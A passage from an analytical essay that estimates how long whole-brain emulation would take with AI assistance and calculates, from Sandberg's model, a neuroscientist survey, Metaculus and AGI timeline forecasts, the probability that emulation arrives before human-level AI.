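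At ExA-SPIM's current price of $175,000 to $250,000, 16,000 microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The memo estimates that the world produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so manufacturers would have to expand enormously. Staining the tissue several times to show more kinds of molecules would further multiply the amount of imaging.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 electron microscopes would take about four years of continuous work to scan a mouse brain. The arithmetic is sound, but the figure doesn't include the delays and failures of a real project. The memo says the scan "took roughly four years", but nobody has done it.

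The chemistry may be slower than the memo assumes. The memo allows four to five days to prepare and image each cubic-millimetre block, and at least several weeks for the whole brain. But the protocol that Zanichelli and colleagues describe takes four to five days for sections only 50 to 70 micrometres thick. Chemicals soak into tissue by diffusion, which takes time proportional to the square of the thickness, so any step limited by diffusion could take nearly 300 times as long in a block a millimetre thick. Thinner slices would avoid the delay, but if each slice stayed a millimetre wide, there would be about 17 times as many pieces to handle.

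One mistake has the opposite effect, because it overstates the volume of gel. The memo gives the width of each swollen block as 16 centimetres, but a one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold is 16 *millimetres* across. The memo's estimate of 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel in process at any time should therefore be about 27 litres.

A trial on mice would have to come first, to check that the scan captures everything the model needs. Eighty of the hypothetical fast microscopes could scan a mouse brain in a month. Most of the trial would be spent preparing tissue, building the model and testing it. The memo allows two months for each attempt, which is optimistic for a test of whether memory and learning stay normal over long periods.

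If the first neuron experiments take two months, two rounds of mouse trials take four months in total, and the human scan takes twelve, the total is 18 months. Using 64,000 microscopes would cut the scan to three months and the total to nine. The memo's own range starts at about six months, if everything works the first time, simulations replace most of the experiments, and somebody spends around $10 billion. Its realistic estimate is more than a year.

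All these totals are close to a minimum. They count from the arrival of AI that can remove every obstacle except the physical ones, and that may come some time after AI that matches people. Each failed mouse trial also adds months, and a failed human scan could add a year.

### Slower forecasts

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thought mind uploading was almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond that period, even with such AI.

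Metaculus forecasters are also doubtful. In November 2025, 76 of them gave a 1% chance that human mind uploading would happen by five years after AGI. On a related question, forecasters gave a 1% chance of uploading before AGI.

The low figure doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI will be slow at biology. On another Metaculus question, 88 forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. They may think emulation is much harder than life extension, or that few people would want to be emulated.

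The 1% is hard to reconcile with the site's forecast for the first full emulation, which gives about a 25% chance by early 2042. Only about two percentage points of that can come from emulations that arrive before AGI or within five years of it. The rest would have to come from cases where AGI arrives before 2037 and emulation follows more than five years later but still by early 2042, which is a narrow window for so much probability. The two groups of forecasters may disagree, or they may be forecasting different events, since "uploading" suggests a copy of a particular person and the question about the first emulation may allow a generic brain.

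### What separates a year from decades

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster. If emulation would take T years without advanced AI, a share s of that time is fixed, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the new wait is

T × (s + (1 − s)/k).

The table applies this to Schons's optimistic date, 22 years away, and to the neuroscientists' median, 99 years away. It assumes that AI makes everything outside the fixed share ten times faster.

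| Share that AI can't speed up | 22 years becomes | 99 years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 6 years | 28 years |
| 50% | 12 years | 54 years |

Even if thinking took no time, a 20% fixed share would leave a wait of 4 to 20 years. The shares are only illustrative, and money can reduce them, because ten times as many microscopes can scan a brain in a tenth of the time. But extra equipment doesn't shorten steps that have to happen in order, such as growing neurons, testing a mouse emulation and then scanning a person.

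The fixed share depends most on the brain's learning rules, which are still unknown. If there is one set of rules for each type of neuron, a year of experiments might be enough. If the rules depend on hormones, sleep, genes and months of past activity, researchers will need far more measurements, and some of the tests will last months. Schons raises a similar worry about neural activity, which might depend on hundreds of kinds of molecular label. AI could discover such a problem sooner, but the laboratory work to fix it would still take time.

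A different scanning method could shorten the schedule. Scanning a living brain without slicing it would remove much of the chemistry, but light scatters in tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that single cells in a mouse brain can be seen only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. According to the memo, even superintelligent AI probably couldn't get around this. That seems a reasonable starting assumption, but nobody can rule out methods not yet thought of.

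Regulation could add almost any delay, and although AI can write an application in minutes, it can't make a legislature change the law. Researchers might get permission fairly quickly to scan a donated brain after its owner's death. Scanning a living volunteer would leave them dead at least until an emulation worked, and most countries would treat the scan as homicide or assisted suicide. A cautious project would also test the process on monkeys first, which adds work on another species and another ethical review.

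### Whether anyone would still want emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that AI could speed up the development of emulation but also remove some of the reasons for it. Human-level AI would probably do both, and these have opposite effects on when emulation arrives.

Demand for emulated workers would fall most. The memo estimates that the 20,000 H100 processors needed for one real-time emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A 2,000-word document would cost a few cents to write with AI and well over $100,000 with an emulation at $40,000 an hour. Hardware will get cheaper, but that will reduce the cost of both. Employers would choose an emulation only for work that had to come from a human mind.

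Some people would want emulations for other reasons. A dying person might want to continue as one, although a year of life would cost $350 million at $40,000 an hour. Doctors could use a generic emulation to test psychiatric drugs, and scientists might want one to understand the brain. These reasons would still exist after AI arrived, but AI could weaken them too. If AI delivered the life extension that Metaculus forecasters expect, fewer people would agree to have their brains sliced.

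A low forecast can therefore reflect weak demand as much as technical difficulty. Someone might give a 20% chance that emulation could be ready within five years of AGI, and a 5% chance that, if it were ready, somebody would pay for it and get permission. Multiplying the two gives the 1% on Metaculus. Someone who expects a rich enthusiast or a government to fund the project should give a much higher figure, even if they agree about the technology.

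### When AI's help could change the order

Human-level AI could speed up emulation but can't make it come first, because the help starts only once that AI exists. For example, if human-level AI arrives in 2035 and cuts the remaining wait for emulation from 40 years to 3, emulation arrives in 2038 instead of 2075.

Only AI below human level could change whether emulation or human-level AI comes first. Such tools already exist, since the small models that Li and colleagues trained do one narrow task better than far more capable general models. If tools like these halved the 22 years to Schons's optimistic date, emulation would arrive in 2037, and it would come first only if human-level AI took more than 11 years. Proofreading tools alone wouldn't save that much time, because the tissue work, the animal trials and the search for funding would remain. The advances that produced better tools would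 also often bring human-level AI closer.

Partial help from AI matters most if AI becomes very good at tracing neurons, fitting models and running laboratory robots, but stalls before it can do most human work. Emulation researchers could use those tools throughout the stall to finish the rest of the pipeline.

Emulation research done before AGI could also shorten the wait afterwards. The memo's guess is that 20 years of this research, costing about $3 billion, would save only three months, because AI would quickly redo most of it. That looks too low if the research produced a working mouse emulation, which would remove the mouse trials from the schedule and show which molecules a human scan has to capture. If AGI is only three years away, the memo's guess that earlier research would save half a month is easier to accept, since nobody is likely to have a mouse emulation by then.

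## Calculating the chance that emulation comes first

A forecaster who has dates for both emulation and human-level AI can combine them into one probability. For each year, multiply the chance that human-level AI arrives then by the chance that emulation has already arrived, and add up the results:

P(emulation first) = Σ P(AI arrives in year *y*) × P(emulation arrives before year *y*).

If AI might never arrive, the sum needs one more term: the chance that AI never arrives multiplied by the chance that emulation ever does. Medians aren't enough for this calculation. Someone whose medians are 2035 for AI and 2065 for emulation still has to estimate how likely AI is to be very late, because that is when emulation has a chance of coming first.

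### Two worked cases

Sandberg's 2014 model, which drew its inputs at random, gives emulation a 2.4% chance of arriving by 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080, if it arrives at all. The calculations below use straight lines between those points and start from zero in 2030, since Sandberg thought emulation very unlikely by then.

Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2033 or 2040. The chance that emulation comes first is

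(0% + 0.7% + 2.4%) / 3 = 1%.

If AI is equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2050 or 2070, the chance is much higher:

(2.4% + 19.8% + 59.4%) / 3 = 27%.

In a fifth of Sandberg's scenarios, computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Multiplying the 27% by 0.8 to account for these scenarios gives 22%.

Almost three-quarters of the 27% comes from the possibility that AI takes until 2070. Moving that date to 2060 would lower the total by six percentage points, while moving the earliest date from 2040 to 2030 would lower it by less than one. The estimate therefore depends much more on the chance that AI takes until the 2060s than on whether it could arrive in 2030 or 2040.

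The table repeats both cases with other emulation dates.

| Emulation dates | AI in 2030, 2033 or 2040 | AI in 2040, 2050 or 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, main version, if emulation ever arrives | 1% | 27% |
| The same, allowing for the 20% of failures | 0.8% | 22% |
| Sandberg, older price data, allowing for 51% of failures | 2% | 18% |
| Sandberg, exponential hardware trend | Close to zero | Under 1% |
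| Neuroscientists, even rise to 10% in 2075 | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Neuroscientists, slow start | Under 0.1% | 2.5% |

The last two rows use the median answers from the 2024 survey of neuroscientists, 10% by 2075 and 50% by 2125. Those answers don't show how the first 10% is spread over the years before 2075. An even rise gives emulation a 1% chance by 2030, which is too high given that nobody has emulated a worm. The slow start uses a lognormal curve, which stays near zero for the first few decades and still matches both survey answers. If respondents assumed that emulation is feasible, the chances in both rows should be lower.

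### Current dates for human-level AI

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts when AI will take over AI development. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two of its forecasters' median dates for this milestone, mid-2028 and mid-2030.

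In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much help from AI by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. After such a large error, the model could need another large correction in either direction.

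Other people who follow AI closely doubt that the change will come so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models finished 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. If Naam is right, the 2027 dates are too early. But an AI that arrives in 2035 instead would still almost certainly come before emulation.

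In 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. The forecast's criteria, which are repeated in the play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, include passing a two-hour Turing test in which people can also send images and audio. *My AI Opinions*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses a test based on jobs and gives a median of 2034.

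A large survey of AI researchers gives later dates. AI Impacts published a new round of the survey in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. Among the 1,580 researchers in the analysis, the median answer was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. The organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. The answers date from December 2024, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

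| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a long Turing test and several other tests | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
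| AI Impacts | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines that could do every occupation | Median 2098 |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the poll, 22% said AGI already exists, in which case emulation can't come first, and another 24% expected AGI within two years. But 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is a reason to keep some probability on much later dates.

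### How much depends on the late tail

The AI Impacts survey shows how much the definition of human-level AI can matter. If AI were certain to arrive in 2042, Sandberg's dates would give emulation a 6% chance of coming first. If AI were certain to arrive in 2098, the chance would be almost 90%, since he sees only about a 10% chance that emulation, if feasible, will arrive after this century. The 2042 date is better here, because AI could match people across most cognitive work long before it could do every job.

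Alexander's dates give a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045. He attributes the very late dates mostly to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". If AGI arrives in 2060 on average when it comes after 2045, emulation has a 41% chance of already existing by then. The overall chance that emulation comes first is then about 11%, of which only 0.6 percentage points come from cases where AGI arrives by 2045.

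Forecasters on Metaculus have moved their late dates for general AI much closer. In late October 2025, a related question (Anthony, 2020) showed a median forecast of June 2033 for the first general AI system, with a 25% chance that it would arrive after June 2045. By the later reading, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates after October 2036. If the arrival dates in that 25% fall 15 years after October 2036 on average, the chance that emulation comes first drops from 11% to 6%.

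Emulation would have a much better chance if the AGI forecast had a longer tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% later or never. If we use 2040 and 2065 as typical dates for the first two groups, and count any emulation this century as coming first in the third, Sandberg's curve gives emulation a 40% chance of coming first, or 32% after allowing for the cases in his model where emulation fails. The neuroscientists' dates give 8–10%. At least half of that 8–10% comes from the cases where AGI doesn't arrive this century.

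Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Slowdowns are one of the main ways AI could be late, so the forecast needs adjusting before it can be used in this calculation. Even without a slowdown, Halstead gave a 20% chance in August that the automated coder would arrive after January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. If human-level AI arrived in 2050 on average in those cases, they would add about four percentage points to the chance that emulation comes first, using Sandberg's dates for emulation.

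### Why the two dates aren't independent

The formula assumes that knowing when AI arrives would not change a forecast of when emulation arrives. A version without this assumption replaces the chance that emulation arrives before year *y* with the chance that it does so *given* that AI arrives in year *y*.

Bell curves show the effect of a link between the dates. Let μ be the average date for each technology, σ its spread, and ρ the correlation between the two dates. Then

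P(emulation first) = Φ((μ_AI − μ_E) / √(σ_AI² + σ_E² − 2ρσ_AIσ_E)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the averages are 2040 for AI and 2070 for emulation, with spreads of 15 and 20 years. With no correlation, the answer is 12%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 5%, and with −0.3 it rises to 15%. Emulation usually wins in this example when AI is unusually late and emulation unusually early, and a positive correlation makes that combination rarer.

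Slower progress in computing would delay both technologies, and so would a war or a halt to research that covered neuroscience as well as AI. This lowers emulation's chances. In the later of the two worked cases, suppose that whatever delays AI until 2050 also delays emulation by 5 years, and whatever delays AI until 2070 delays emulation by 10. The 27% becomes

(2.4% + 11.1% + 40.9%) / 3 = 18%.

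Emulation would be more likely to come first if a halt stopped only AI, or if a slump in AI moved its researchers into neuroscience. A forecaster who expects AI to be late therefore also needs to judge what will delay it.

Brain research that helps AI developers lowers emulation's chances, because the futures with the fastest neuroscience also tend to have earlier AI.

Narrow AI tools could slightly raise the chance that emulation comes first, but help from human-level AI can't, because it starts only after AI has come first. Using emulation dates that already include that help would overstate the chance.

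Metaculus forecasters, for example, gave a 25% chance of a full emulation by January 2042, with a median date of November 2073. If the 25% builds up evenly from late 2025, combining it with the site's 2026 dates for AI gives about a 13% chance that emulation comes first. Asked directly, the forecasters put that chance at about 1%. Much of the difference would disappear if they expect most early emulations to depend on AI, as some of their other answers suggest. In 2026 they gave a 0.5% chance of mind uploading before AGI and a 4.5% chance of it by five years after AGI, with the latter up from 1% in November 2025. Even 4.5% is too low to account for all of the 25%, though.

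The calculation should use dates for emulation in a world without human-level AI. The play-money market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* is based on that condition. It gives a 38% chance, well above the 25% on Sandberg's curve and the 6% or less that the neuroscientists' dates imply, but only a few traders have bet on it.

### What 1% and 10% imply

The rule that voids the Metaculus question if neither technology arrives before 2060 doesn't explain the low estimate there. Applying the rule to the later worked case means counting emulation in the 2070 scenario only if it arrives by 2060, then dividing by the chance that the question isn't voided. The result is 26%, compared with 27% without the rule, because the rule also removes futures in which neither technology has arrived.

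The 1% estimate makes sense mainly because forecasters expect AI soon. With the 2026 dates for general AI and the same assumption about the last quarter, Sandberg's curve gives 6%, or 5% after allowing for failures. The neuroscientists' dates give between 0.2% and 2%. Delays that affect both technologies would lower all these figures, so 1% is within the reasonable range.

To give emulation a 10% chance of coming first, a forecaster has to believe both that AI could be very late and that emulation could arrive without its help. A 25% chance that AI takes until about 2060 would be enough if emulation had a 40% chance of arriving before then. If the chance of that delay is only 10%, emulation would have to be certain to arrive in time. Alexander's dates come close to the first combination, but only with Sandberg's curve and only if whatever delays AI doesn't also delay neuroscience.

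The neuroscientists' dates give emulation at most a 7% chance of arriving by 2060, so its chance of coming first would be below 10% even if AI were certain to take until then. That chance would reach 10% if AI were certain to take until 2075, or if there were a substantial chance that AI doesn't arrive this century. Someone who trusts the market's 38% could reach 10% with a 26% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive before 2053.
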